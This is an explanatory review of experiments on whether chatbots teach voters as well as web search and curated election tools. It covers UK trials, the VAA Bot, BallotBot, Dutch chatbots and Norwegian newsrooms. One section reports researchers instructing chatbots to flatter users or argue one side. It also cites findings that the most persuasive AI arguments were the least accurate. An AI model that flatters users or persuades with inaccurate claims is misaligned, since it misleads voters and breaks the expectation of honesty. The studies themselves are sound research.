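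## Experiments comparing chatbots with web search

The most direct way to compare AI search with ordinary web search is to randomly assign people to use a chatbot or a search engine, then compare what the two groups know. Several teams have run such experiments on political topics. None tested people on the official positions of real parties, although a quiz used in the United States and India came close.

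### The British trials, step by step

Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,858 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 1,147 joined a trial that compared chatbots with search engines. The other 1,711 used chatbots with different hidden instructions.

The comparison with search engines had four steps:

1. Participants rated statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The statements came from a pool of 64, with eight true and eight false ones for each topic.
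2. The researchers randomly picked two of the four topics for each person, and randomly gave each person either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model). The chatbots had no web search.
3. Participants researched their two topics with that tool.
4. They rated statements on all four topics again.

People may change their answers simply because they have seen the questions before, so the two topics that a person didn't research serve as a control. According to the UK AI Security Institute, beliefs about those topics also became more accurate, but less so than beliefs about the researched topics. The effect of research is the difference between the two improvements.

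Doing research raised participants' truth discernment by 0.26, and the chatbot group gained 0.02 more than the search group. The chatbot group was also 6 to 10% faster.

These figures are shifts in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), not steps on the seven-point scale. They come from an ordered-logit model, which treats the ratings as ordered categories. If someone had a 50% chance of rating a true claim at 5 or higher, a shift of 0.26 would raise that chance to about 56%, so either tool had a modest effect.

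### Whether the two tools were equivalent

The paper's title claims that chatbots increase political knowledge "as effectively as" web search. To support that, the trial has to rule out differences large enough to matter, not just measure a small difference.

The plausible difference between chatbot users' and search users' gains ranges from -0.09 to 0.13. Search users gained 0.26, so chatbot users would have gained about 0.17 at the lower end, a third less, and 0.39 at the upper end, half as much again. If the same ratios held for party positions, a voter who would learn ten positions from web search might learn anywhere from six or seven to fifteen from a chatbot.

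Luettgau and colleagues treated any difference between -0.05 and 0.05 as practically zero. They report that their interval encloses this region and take that as support for equivalence. Under the usual rule, however, researchers may declare two treatments equivalent only if the whole interval lies *inside* the region. The paper's rule makes a finding of equivalence more likely when the sample is small. A trial with 20 people would produce a very wide interval, which would almost certainly enclose the region whatever the true difference was.

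Under the usual rule, the result is inconclusive. Even if the measured difference had been zero, the interval would need to be less than half as wide to fit inside the region. Since an interval narrows with the square root of the sample size, that would take nearly five times as many people, or about 5,500. The researchers based their sample size on similar studies and didn't calculate in advance how many participants they needed.

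The trial does support the weaker claim that these chatbots, on average, left people better informed than before. Even the lowest plausible gain for chatbot users is well above zero. Many people had feared that chatbots would leave users less informed.

### What the claims in the trials covered

The 64 statements covered topics such as the cost of housing asylum seekers, the number of knife offences and the effects of long Covid. None concerned what a party wants to do. The true statements came from reports by think tanks of various political leanings.

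A few of the labels are doubtful. The researchers marked as true the claim that renewables already provide half of the UK's energy, but that is roughly their share of electricity, and their share of all energy is much lower. They marked as false the claim that some scientists have argued that lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, although some have. A participant who checked these claims carefully could have lost marks for it. Such items probably affected both groups, and they make a real difference between the tools harder to detect.

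Unlike voters at home, participants also rated a list of statements before they started their research, so they had a good idea of what to look up.

The chatbots that Luettgau and colleagues used could not search the web. This matters more for party positions than for these topics, because someone with a search engine could open the latest manifesto. In a trial about party positions, those chatbots might well have done worse than web search. A chatbot that searches the web could open the manifesto too, so the result could be different.

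In Siegel Family Endowment's interview *AI and the Search for Truth*, Kylan Rutherford explained the choice of Perplexity for an experiment comparing it with Google on belief in misinformation. Perplexity fetches current pages before it answers, which Rutherford said the free version of ChatGPT couldn't do when the experiment began. Most chatbot products now can, so results from models without web access describe a kind of AI search that fewer and fewer voters use.

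The participants in the British trials also differed from the electorate. About 52% were 35 or younger and fewer than 3% were over 65, while 23% of voters in the researchers' weighted survey were 65 or over. At least 57% had a university education, and 45% used a chatbot weekly or daily. The sample may be closer to the people who ask chatbots about politics, which makes it better evidence about them than about voters in general.

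The participants answered soon after short research sessions, and their gains may have faded later, as the chatbot group's lead did in *BallotBot*.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

The trial with 1,711 people tested the effects of instructing a chatbot to be biased. All participants used GPT-4o. For some, the researchers added hidden instructions that gave the chatbot the user's opinions on the topic and told it to be sycophantic by flattering and agreeing with the user. For others, the instructions told it to argue for one side, which the researchers chose at random. The rest used the ordinary version.

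Discernment rose about as much with the altered chatbots as with the ordinary one. The trial had no web search group, so concluding that a persuasive chatbot informs people as well as web search requires combining results from two separate trials.

Larger experiments on persuasion give more reason to worry. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people. These included 91,000 AI conversations, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). The topics included the cost of living, public sector pay and mortgage rates. Arguments with the most information were the most persuasive, but the most persuasive arguments also tended to be the least accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new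 study finds* (2025). This is probably because a model that has to produce more facts per minute runs out of accurate ones.

The two experiments differ in ways that can account for most of the gap between their seemingly contradictory results. Kobi Hackenburg and Christopher Summerfield worked on both.

The biggest difference is that Luettgau and colleagues told the persuasive chatbot to use only true information and logical arguments and not to deceive the user. This made it one-sided but careful. A campaign has no reason to add such instructions, so the trial is closer to a best case for persuasive chatbots.

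The studies also differ in what they measured. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far opinions moved and how accurate the chatbots' claims were, while Luettgau and colleagues measured belief in a fixed list of statements. If a chatbot invented a figure about hospital waiting times while arguing against immigration, a user might believe it, but Luettgau and colleagues' trial would not detect this because no statement on its list mentions waiting times.

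The role of the user may also matter. In the British trials, people asked questions and the chatbot answered them, whether or not it was slanted. Someone checking a particular claim has more control over what she is told than someone using a chatbot set up to change her mind.

Persuasion and learning can also go together. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, published by the American think tank AEI, discusses an experiment by Lin and colleagues in *Nature* with more than 2,000 participants. In that experiment, a chatbot shifted people's views by 3.9 points. The AEI article raises the possibility that such chatbots work partly by filling gaps in what people know about the opposing candidate. If so, some of the people who changed their minds would have scored better on a test of that candidate's positions. A measure of preferences can't distinguish them from people who changed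 their minds because of a false claim.

Ordinary AI search products aren't instructed to win votes for a party, so these findings apply mainly to chatbots that campaigns or activists build, though voters may not know which kind they are using.

### Chatbots compared with no help

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two experiments on nationally representative American samples, one about crime rates and the other about vaccine safety. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or no outside help. The group with no help represents voters who would otherwise look up nothing.

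People with ChatGPT learned more than people with no help and felt confident in what they had learned. On both topics, their learning and confidence did not differ substantially from the Google group's. This matches the pattern in the British trials, though the country was different and the test was designed separately. As with those trials, not finding a substantial difference does not rule one out.

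Taylor and Richey also report that engaging directly with ChatGPT improved comprehension of the material compared with Google. This seems inconsistent with the finding of no difference in learning. If comprehension improved only among people who really used the chatbot, those people may have been more diligent, and the fair comparison would be with the most diligent Google users.

Crime rates and vaccine safety are well documented, but a small party's policy on vocational schools may not be, so the gain over having no help could be smaller for questions about that policy. It could also be larger, since most people start out knowing almost nothing about such a policy.

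### Chatbots on debated topics

*Search or Chat?* (August 2026) is the most recent of these trials. Yu, Ersen and colleagues gave 194 people either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. Each person researched one contested statement, such as whether schools should require uniforms or whether society should ban bottled water.

Participants listed arguments for and against the statement before and after their research, then explained their own position. The researchers counted the new arguments and scored the explanations for coherence and number of perspectives. They avoided a quiz because its questions would have told participants what to look for, a weakness of the British trials.

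The researchers expected the chatbot users to do worse on both measures but found no significant difference on either. Chatbot users spent more time with their tool than search users did. The researchers suggest that how strongly people already felt about the topic, and how willing they were to admit they might be wrong, could matter more for learning than the tool.

With 97 people in each group, a trial would usually fail to detect any difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much scores vary between people). That is a large effect for a few minutes of reading, so the finding does not rule out moderate harm or benefit. GPT-5 mini also did most of the scoring. A researcher who rescored 20 answers agreed closely with it, but a check that small might not reveal a slight bias toward answers phrased like the model's own.

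Melumad and Yun's experiments had far more participants, and found that people who learned from AI summaries gained shallower knowledge. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, the researchers' own account in PsyPost, describes two attempts to rule out other explanations. In one, ChatGPT users and Google users saw the same facts. In the other, everyone used Google, but some read the standard results and others read an AI Overview. Both times, people who read the summary still ended up with shallower knowledge than people who worked through links.

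The AI Overview comparison is the most useful for elections because many more voters read overviews than consult chatbots. But it concerned general learning, and the researchers judged depth partly from the advice participants wrote, which was shorter and more generic after they read a summary. A voter can write a short, generic paragraph about housing and still know that the Greens support rent control.

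### A news chatbot in the United States and India

The experiment closest to party positions comes from Kokil Jaidka and Shaz Furniturewala, who almost certainly describe it in two preprints. *The News with ChatGPT* reports an experiment with 921 people in the United States and India. The supplement to *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* lists 922 people: 215 Americans who took part in English and 212 in Spanish, and 225 Indians who took part in English and 270 in Hindi. The countries, languages, tools and outcomes match. Counting the preprints as two experiments would give the result double weight.

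Jaidka and Furniturewala first audited Google News and a system they call GPT-4o News. They sent the two systems more than 80,000 queries in eleven countries, asking about a named party's policies and achievements on an issue in the 2024 elections, and collected 592,008 articles. GPT-4o News returned less relevant and more controversial articles than Google News, but its sources were slightly less partisan.

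The researchers built GPT-4o News from a recipe that OpenAI publishes for developers, so it differs from the ChatGPT that voters use. GPT-4o rewrites the query, a news database supplies articles, and the system ranks them. The researchers compared it with ChatGPT on about 80 American queries. The shares of credible sources were nearly the same (88% and 87%), but 72% of the articles from GPT-4o News came from left-leaning outlets, compared with 55% for ChatGPT. Both Google News and GPT-4o News returned less relevant articles for poorer countries. They found almost nothing relevant for Panama and Singapore, so a voter there who asked about a party's policies would have got little from either.

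Participants took a quiz and then received news about a party, either as a plain list of articles from Google News or GPT-4o News, or through a chatbot that drew on one of those two sets. Both chatbots ran on Meta's Llama 3.1, although the abstract refers to people "exposed to GPT-4o". The quiz included a question about what Democratic candidates would probably do about climate policy compared with 2020. The answers came from news coverage, not party platforms, but this is the only one of these trials with questions about parties.

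Users of the GPT-4o News chatbot scored 0.41 higher on knowledge than people who read the Google News list, and users of the Google News chatbot scored 0.33 higher, apparently in standard deviations. Reading the plain list from GPT-4o News made almost no difference (0.05). So the gain came from using a chatbot, and the source of the articles hardly mattered.

That gain is weak evidence of learning, because the abstract describes it as self-reported, perceived learning. If the scores instead come from the quiz, chatbot users had a large advantage over people who read the lists, because the chatbots were given the quiz questions and instructed to tutor users through them. Users of the two chatbots also spent much more time on the task and were more confident afterward.

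The effect on misinformation is harder to interpret. According to the abstract, chatbot users became worse at telling true from false, and the decline was larger among people who weren't men. The supplement gives separate figures that make it possible to check this:

| Chatbot, compared with the Google News list | Knowledge, women | Knowledge, men | Misinformation score, women | Misinformation score, men |
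|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing on GPT-4o News | +0.62 | +0.31 | +0.09 | -0.33 |
| Drawing on Google News | +0.75 | +0.12 | +0.19 | -0.18 |

The supplement labels the misinformation score "discernment" in one table, where a decrease would be bad, and "susceptibility" in another, where a decrease would be good. The two tables seem to contain the same variable, because the men's and women's figures for the GPT-4o News chatbot in one average -0.19, which is the overall figure in the other.

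Neither reading of the score fits the whole abstract. If the score measures discernment, the chatbots made people worse at spotting falsehoods, but the decline was among men. If it measures susceptibility, the chatbots made people harder to fool on average. Discernment seems more likely, since it matches the abstract's main claim. Even then, the overall effect is small and only just statistically significant, and with fifteen such comparisons in the table, one could easily reach significance by chance.

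The knowledge figures are also hard to reconcile with the supplement's title, which says that chatbot-guided search can widen gender gaps in political knowledge. Among readers of the Google News list, men scored 0.22 higher than women. Both chatbots helped women more than men, which erased the men's lead.

### Why the results conflict

| Trial | What people used | What the researchers measured | Chatbot or AI summary, compared with the alternative |
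|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Chatbot without web search, or search engine | Belief in true and false claims | Difference of 0.02, with an interval from -0.09 to 0.13 |
| Taylor and Richey | ChatGPT, Google or no help | Learning about crime and vaccines | Better than no help, similar to Google |
| *Search or Chat?* | GPT-5 mini or search engine | New arguments and quality of reasoning | No significant difference |
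| Melumad and Yun | AI summary or web links | Depth of knowledge | Shallower |
| Jaidka and Furniturewala | Chatbot or list of news articles | Knowledge and response to misinformation | More knowledge, probably worse discernment |

Much of the conflict comes from measuring different outcomes. A chatbot or a search engine can usually supply the one fact needed to agree or disagree with a short claim. Writing good advice takes several connected facts, and people who have opened and compared pages have more to draw on. Both findings could therefore be true of the same person.

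Some questions about party positions concern a single fact, such as whether the CDU wants to keep the debt brake. For these, the trials that found similar results for chatbots and web search are the better guide, as long as the chatbot has current information. Questions about why the CDU wants to keep it, and what it would cut to do so, are closer to what Melumad and Yun tested.

The experiments also compare chatbots with different alternatives. A search engine lets people look for whatever they need, but the American and Indian experiment used a fixed list of articles. Some of the chatbot's advantage in that experiment could therefore come from the weakness of the list, and a comparison with ordinary Google Search might have shown a smaller gain or none.

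Chatbot users were faster in the British trials but slower in *Search or Chat?* and in the American and Indian experiment. How people use that time may matter more. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of political conversations with chatbots, concluded that learning depended more on users' engagement and their confidence in their ability to understand politics than on the chatbot's explanations. Engaged users may already have been better learners, so the finding can't show that more engagement would help everyone else. It does suggest why the average across all users can be close to zero even when some of them learn a lot.

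Averaging these trials together would therefore be misleading, because belief in claims, lists of arguments and reported learning are different outcomes. The average would depend mostly on how many trials measured each one.

### How the question shapes the answer

How people phrase a question also affects what they learn. Leung and Urminsky (2025) showed this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants, reported in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. People tend to choose search terms that reflect what they already believe. The tool then returns the results most relevant to those terms, so people's beliefs change little.

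In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and wrote the search term they would use for each. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned in one direction. The lean tended to match the person's belief, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). Real searches show the same tendency. Between the 2020 presidential election and the inauguration, people in states with more Republican voters were more likely to search for "Trump won" than for "Biden won".

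To test whether search terms themselves change beliefs, the researchers randomly assigned them. Some people searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad". Their opinions afterwards differed by 1.39 standard deviations, a very large gap between groups that should have started with the same views on average. The gaps were smaller for crime rates (0.29) and petrol prices (0.54).

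The effect also appeared when the researchers showed 774 people ChatGPT 3.5's answers to one-sided prompts of this kind. The gap was about half a standard deviation for nuclear energy, crime rates and petrol prices, even though the answers explicitly mentioned the opposing view. That is much smaller than the gap with Google for nuclear energy but larger for crime, so the studies don't show that either tool is generally safer. ChatGPT 3.5 is also a very old model.

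When the researchers asked participants about their motives, only 5% to 11% said they wanted their beliefs confirmed, and the effect remained without them. Someone who thinks a party is hostile to farmers may sincerely type "why do the Greens want to cut farm subsidies". If the party wants to redirect the subsidies to smaller farms, an answer that sticks closely to the question could leave her more confident in a mistaken belief about its position. The test by Lachenmaier and colleagues, in which a model accepted a false claim about the AfD, is an extreme case of the same problem.

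In a small study on caffeine's health effects, people who ran a second search were no less attached to their original view than people who ran only one. Asking people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

Changing the chatbot's instructions worked better. In one study, 793 people each wrote a question about how age affects mental ability, a topic the researchers chose because of the debate about Joe Biden's age. A custom chatbot answered each question in at most about 250 words. The researchers instructed it to give half of the people the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other half a balanced answer with several perspectives. People who got balanced answers viewed older people's abilities more favourably afterwards (3.98 against 3.40 on the rating scale) and found the answers just as useful and relevant.

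The narrow search effect could help explain why many trials find little difference between chatbots and search engines. If the wording of a question determines much of the results, people who ask the same thing will get similar material from either tool. The trials may also understate this effect. In the British trials, participants had already seen statements on both sides of each topic, and in *Search or Chat?* they had to list arguments for and against before they began. Both would tend to broaden the questions people then asked.

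Leung and Urminsky measured how far beliefs moved, and most of their topics have no official answer to check those beliefs against. A balanced answer can also mislead voters about a party's position, because that question has a correct answer. If the Greens' manifesto supports rent control, a chatbot that offers several perspectives on whether the party supports it would leave a voter less sure of that fact.

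## Experiments with chatbots built on official election documents

Other researchers have come closer to testing voters on real parties' positions by building their own election chatbots. Most of these are grounded, meaning they answer from documents the researchers chose, such as party platforms or an official voter guide. This should make them more reliable than a general chatbot, so the experiments are better evidence of what a carefully built tool can teach voters than of what ChatGPT can.

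### The VAA Bot

Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto and Donald Green and Yamil Velez of Columbia University worked on the VAA Bot, a chatbot version of a voting advice application (VAA). A conventional VAA presents the same statements to everyone, whereas the VAA Bot discusses the issues each user cares about. It bases its answers on passages it retrieves from party platforms, speeches and voter guides. The team described its results in a 2025 preprint, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions*, and published them in *PNAS* that December.

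The three experiments involved nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who identified with no party. The largest had 2,000 participants and took place close to the 2024 presidential election. According to Macdonald (2026), an article from Sevi's university, participants' knowledge of party positions rose by about 13 percentage points on the issues they personally cared about and about 4 points on other issues.

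This experiment is the best evidence so far that an AI tool can teach people party positions. Knowledge rose by 13 points on the issues people asked about and 4 points on the others, which suggests that people mostly learned what they asked about. If a voter asks about two of a campaign's ten issues and makes these gains, the average gain across all ten is just under 6 points. A study that tested only the voter's two favourite issues would find a gain of 13 points, more than twice as much.

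Macdonald doesn't describe what the comparison group did. If the group received no information about the parties, the 13-point gain measures the chatbot's benefit over looking up nothing, and it would not be evidence that the chatbot teaches more than reading the same platforms or filling in an ordinary VAA. The article doesn't mention a later test either, so the gains may have faded.

Learning the parties' positions was also easier than in most elections outside the United States, because there were only two main parties and they disagree on most prominent issues. German or Dutch voters have to keep track of seven or more parties, some with similar positions.

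### Why party evaluations barely moved

The VAA Bot had little effect on which party people preferred or how they intended to vote. Sevi attributes this to American politics being so polarised that young people may not want to align with a party even when they know more about it. She expects the result could differ in Canada, where the team plans to use the chatbot in high schools.

Another possibility is that changes in opposite directions cancelled out. If one participant learns that the Republicans share her view on taxes and likes them more, while another learns that they don't and likes them less, the average rating can stay the same. Germann and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments with an ordinary VAA in the 2024 British election. They checked whether people moved towards the parties the tool had recommended to them, and found that they did. What people had learned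 about their closeness to the parties also lasted.

Voters can also know a party's policy without trusting the party. For example, someone may correctly learn that a party wants cheaper childcare but doubt that the party will deliver it.

If anything, the lack of an effect on evaluations makes the finding about knowledge easier to interpret, because a chatbot that gave slanted answers would probably have pushed its users towards one side.

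### BallotBot: looking up an answer

Ash and colleagues tested knowledge of ballot measures, not parties, but their experiment separates what people can look up from what they remember. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 California voters online and randomly assigned each to one of three measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or penalties for theft and drug crimes. They gave half of the participants the state's official guide to that measure and the other half BallotBot, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and answered only from the same guide. Both groups therefore had the same information and differed only in how they accessed it.

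Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions with the guide or chatbot open in the survey window, earning 20 cents for each correct answer. Two basic questions had answers on the first page or two of the guide, and three in-depth questions had answers further on, such as the share of Californians who live in places that already have rent control. The researchers worded the answers so that people couldn't find them with a simple text search. A week later, participants took a shorter quiz without either source.

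| Outcome | Official guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions right, source open | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| In-depth questions right, source open | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Overconfidence on in-depth questions | 24.8% | 11.2% |
| Questions right a week later, no source | 66.2% | 65.9% |

BallotBot users scored 13.7 points higher than the guide group on in-depth questions, an 18% improvement on that group's score. BallotBot's advantage came from finding facts deeper in the text. Its users did no better on basic questions, probably because readers can find information on the first page of a guide as easily as a chatbot can.

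Overconfidence, meaning high certainty in a wrong answer, fell by 55%. Ash and colleagues take this as a sign that BallotBot made people better at judging their own answers. A simpler explanation is that people gave fewer wrong answers to be overconfident about. The share of wrong answers fell by 56%, so a BallotBot user who got an answer wrong was probably about as sure of it as a guide reader who got one wrong. This matters for chatbots that make more mistakes than BallotBot did.

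The logs contain 6,805 messages from participants to BallotBot, and about a third were simply pasted quiz questions. In 11% of cases the chatbot replied that it had no answer, even though the researchers had based the quiz on the guide it was searching. BallotBot users were about seven seconds faster on each in-depth question, but that difference disappears in an analysis that gives less weight to a few very slow answers.

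### BallotBot: remembering an answer

In the quiz a week later, BallotBot users scored 0.3 points lower than guide readers. If their original advantage had lasted, they would have scored about 9 points higher on that quiz's mix of questions. The margin of error runs from about 4 points worse to 3 points better, so a small lasting benefit is possible, but not one close to the original gain.

The experiment can't show whether BallotBot users learned more and then forgot it, because nobody took an unaided test on the first day. Some users may have pasted the questions into the chatbot and copied the answers without learning them, in which case the first quiz measured how well they could look things up.

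Both groups may have learned something, even though they scored the same. Both got about 66% right without help, far more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But every participant had received one of the two sources, so the experiment can't separate what they learned from what they already knew.

Two problems make the later quiz less precise, though neither is likely to have hidden a large effect. About 20% of participants didn't return for it, and they were on average four years younger than those who did, but the dropout rate was similar in both trial groups. According to the trial's registration, Ash and colleagues planned for 2,400 participants and ended up with about 60% of that number.

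Participants could keep using their source during the week, and the researchers sent them a reminder with a link. About 13% of the guide group and 14% of the BallotBot group opened it. BallotBot users who went back scored 9 points higher on the later quiz than those who didn't. Guide readers who went back did no better on the quiz but wrote better explanations of how they planned to vote. Participants chose whether to go back, so neither result shows that going back helped. The BallotBot users who went back were older and more often Democrats than the rest, and they may have cared more.

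BallotBot also seemed to make people more curious. At the end of the first survey, 11.6% of its users clicked through to another ballot measure, compared with 6.8% of guide readers. When participants could look up a question of their own, BallotBot users spent 80% longer on it than guide readers but were no more likely to report finding the answer. They may have spent some of that extra time typing and waiting for replies.

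A tool like BallotBot would therefore help a voter who uses it while filling in a postal ballot, but it would be no better than reading the guide for someone who votes at a polling station a week later.

### Chatbots that explain a questionnaire

*I Need a CAVAA*, by the Dutch researchers Kamoen and Liebrecht (2022), tested whether adding a chatbot to a voting advice application (VAA) helps people with statements they don't understand. In an online experiment with 229 people, those who had the chatbot felt better informed and answered more factual questions correctly than users of an ordinary VAA. But the two tools had different layouts, and there was no election at the time.

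For *In Pursuit of Informed Voters*, Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout (2026) copied the 30 statements of StemWijzer before the 2023 Dutch parliamentary election and added a chatbot to one version. For each statement, users could click a button to see what a term meant, what the current situation was, or the arguments for and against. They could also type a question. Software identified the question, but people had written all the answers in advance, so the chatbot could not make up answers.

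In a laboratory study with 93 students, chatbot users rated their own knowledge at 4.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.12 for the others. On a quiz of seven factual questions, they got 3.11 right, compared with 3.02, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then repeated the study with 144 people they approached in places such as hairdressers and tattoo shops. Again the chatbot raised participants' ratings of their own knowledge but not their quiz scores. This held for people with both high and low political sophistication (a combination of education and interest in politics).

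These studies are small. With about 72 people in each group, the second would usually miss any difference smaller than roughly half a standard deviation, so the chatbot may have taught people a little. But the gain in perceived knowledge was large enough to detect in both studies, while any gain in tested knowledge was not.

Neither study tested whether people knew which parties agreed with a statement. The quiz covered the issues themselves, such as whether the Netherlands stores carbon dioxide underground. Understanding a statement better does help someone see what it means for a party to agree with it. The measure of perceived knowledge included whether the tool helped people understand the parties' positions, but no button in either study stated a party's position. To learn one from the chatbot, users had to type a question, which they did for only 2% to 3% of the statements they saw.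 Of the 54 questions that the students typed, 16 were about party positions, and the chatbot answered fewer than half of the 54 correctly.

In a third study, before the 2024 European election, Kamoen and colleagues compared the chatbot with a VAA that offered the same explanations through ordinary buttons and links. The 159 participants rated the two tools about equally, but those using the buttons and links looked up information more often.

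*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a much larger American experiment. Shortly before the 2024 election, 5,432 registered voters received AI-written material as either an article or a conversation with a chatbot. Some of the material warned against false rumours about election fraud. The article reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did. However, only a tenth of the participants were assigned to the article, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. It also measured belief in rumours rather than knowledge of party positions.

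Together with the BallotBot results, these findings suggest that conversation helps mainly when the answer is buried in a long document, and that a button is enough when someone has already written a short explanation. A voter who wants to know one party's view on wind farms might therefore learn as much from a well-organised table of party positions as from a chatbot.

### What participants reported about themselves

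Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, replaced the questionnaire with a conversation. Before the 2024 European election, 331 people in Germany talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o. They could ask it anything about the election, then choose parties and topics and respond to up to ten policy statements. The chatbot explained how their views compared with the parties'. Half of the participants spent more than ten minutes using it.

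Participants found the chatbot informative and liked its simple language. Those with less education were more likely to feel informed. In interviews with ten of the users, people said the conversation had prompted them to reflect on their opinions without necessarily changing them. Many participants did not fully trust the chatbot, because language models make things up and it didn't disclose its sources.

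That caution was reasonable. Unlike the VAA Bot, this chatbot had no documents to consult. The researchers left out retrieval to keep the tool simple, so GPT-4o answered from its training. The study also had no comparison group and did not quiz participants. They were a poor match for the voters who most need help, since 88% had already used the Wahl-O-Mat, compared with an estimated 37% of German voters.

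A much larger American experiment had a better comparison group, but its team has not reported giving participants a quiz either. During the 2024 campaign, a team based mostly at Stanford built a voter guide chatbot on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of American politics. They tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. According to *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), a summary of the research, users rated the chatbot's information as trustworthy and unbiased, said they were more likely to vote, and felt more positive about supporters of the other party.

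Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* adds that the comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred, which is the right comparison for measuring a net effect. The page also reports that chatbot users chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences. Some of them must have learned something about the candidates for that to happen, but, as with VAAs, better matches do not measure what people know.

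The experiments therefore offer much less evidence about tested knowledge than their number suggests.

| Study | Compared with | Tested knowledge | Self-reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAA Bot, in Macdonald | Not described | Party positions: up 13 points on own issues, 4 on others | Little change in party preference or voting intention |
| Ash and colleagues | Official guide | Ballot measures: up 13.7 points on in-depth questions with the source open, no difference a week later | No clear change in turnout |
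| Kamoen and Liebrecht | VAA without chatbot | Facts: higher | Felt better informed |
| Kamoen and colleagues, 2023 election | VAA without chatbot | Facts about issues: no difference | Felt better informed |
| Zhu and colleagues | Nothing | None | Felt informed |
| Stanford Impact Labs | Preferred source | None reported | Trust in the tool, more intention to vote, warmer feelings towards opponents |

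Only the VAA Bot experiments tested knowledge of party positions.

### Chosen documents or the open web

Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that election tools should ideally use a curated, verified database, whereas existing ones draw on the whole internet. Researchers in Iceland have measured the strengths and weaknesses of each approach.

Iceland was preparing for a referendum on 29 August 2026 about whether to resume talks on joining the EU. Evrópuvefur, an independent information service at the University of Iceland, planned to answer the public's questions with AI. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini models answer 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that experts had written for the service and once by searching the web. Five specialists then reviewed 449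 of the answers and marked any cited source they considered unfit.

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers (65 of 187), almost always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the service's own articles far less often, and only for being out of date. How well a web answer was written and how closely it fitted the question did not predict whether its sources were sound, so readers who judge an answer by its fluency would miss the problem.

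The articles in the closed collection dated from 2011 to 2013, so it often contained nothing on the events of 2026, and the model then declined to answer. The web version answered far more of the questions. Among answers that addressed the question, most of the difference in quality between the two methods disappeared.

As a middle way, the researchers let the model search the web but told it which sites to trust. Listing these sites in the instructions had little effect, raising the share of citations to them from 12% to 21%. Across all 287 web answers, the model never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source.

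The study is a limited guide to what voters would learn. A model generated the questions, so they may differ from what Icelanders would ask. The specialists flagged weak sources, but an answer that cites a partisan blog may still be correct. Still, a chatbot about party positions would face the same trade-off. A complete set of current manifestos would be easier to assemble than an archive on the whole EU debate, and it would be enough to answer most questions about official positions. But a chatbot limited to manifestos couldn't answer questions about issues that arose after they were published, and it would present each party as the party wants to be seen.

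Chatbots that work from official documents can still give wrong answers. More than half of WAHLWEISE's answers departed from the official positions, even though it worked from party manifestos.

### Why Norwegian newsrooms dropped their election chatbots

News organisations with large audiences could bring such tools to the public, and several in Norway planned to. For *The GenAI Catch-22*, Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) interviewed nine managers and journalists at the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the newspapers VG and Dagbladet between January and November 2025, a period that included Norway's parliamentary election on 8 September.

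In January, TV2, VG and Dagbladet all expected to offer chatbots that would answer questions about politics and might replace their party quizzes, Norway's equivalent of VAAs. During the 2024 American election, VG's chatbot had answered around 100,000 questions, and a TV2 chatbot with the face of one of the channel's news anchors had answered about 70,000. NRK didn't allow AI-generated services for the public but explored whether AI could let people customise its quiz.

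By the end of the summer, all four had given up these plans because they couldn't get the systems to answer accurately enough. VG's manager suggested that the number of parties was to blame, since 22 ran in Norway and nine won seats. Norwegians also asked more detailed questions about their own election than about the American one, and the newsrooms set a higher standard for it. This is some of the best available evidence that a chatbot that answers accurately about two parties may be less accurate about nine, though it comes from managers' accounts, not published tests.

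The other reason was that readers showed little interest. In NRK's tests, people preferred choosing topics from a list to describing their interests in their own words. TV2's manager likewise said that a chatbot requires more of people than information journalists have already selected.

The traditional quizzes remained popular. People completed NRK's 2.9 million times and VG's 2.2 million times, in an election with 3.2 million votes. But journalists used AI to help make them, by searching the party programmes and drafting summaries. TV2 gave the job to a student intern, who told the researchers she was responsible for four or five errors in the quiz and had sometimes not checked AI answers that looked right. Dagbladet's journalist used AI to help place the parties on a scale. NRK's quiz maker, the most experienced of those interviewed, stopped using it because correcting its mistakes took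 longer than doing the work himself.

None of the quizzes carried a label about AI, so a voter who got a wrong idea of a party's position from TV2's quiz may not have known that it came from a language model. Surveys about chatbot use would not count such voters.

### From curated tools to general chatbots

The size of the VAA Bot's and BallotBot's gains probably doesn't carry over to a general chatbot, because those gains depend on the answers being right. Voters with the official guide open got 76% of BallotBot's in-depth questions right, so a general chatbot would have to exceed that to beat the guide. The best model in the large German test, which had no web access, gave the party's official position 67% of the time. That test used different questions and older models, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how easily a 13-point gain could shrink or turn into a loss.

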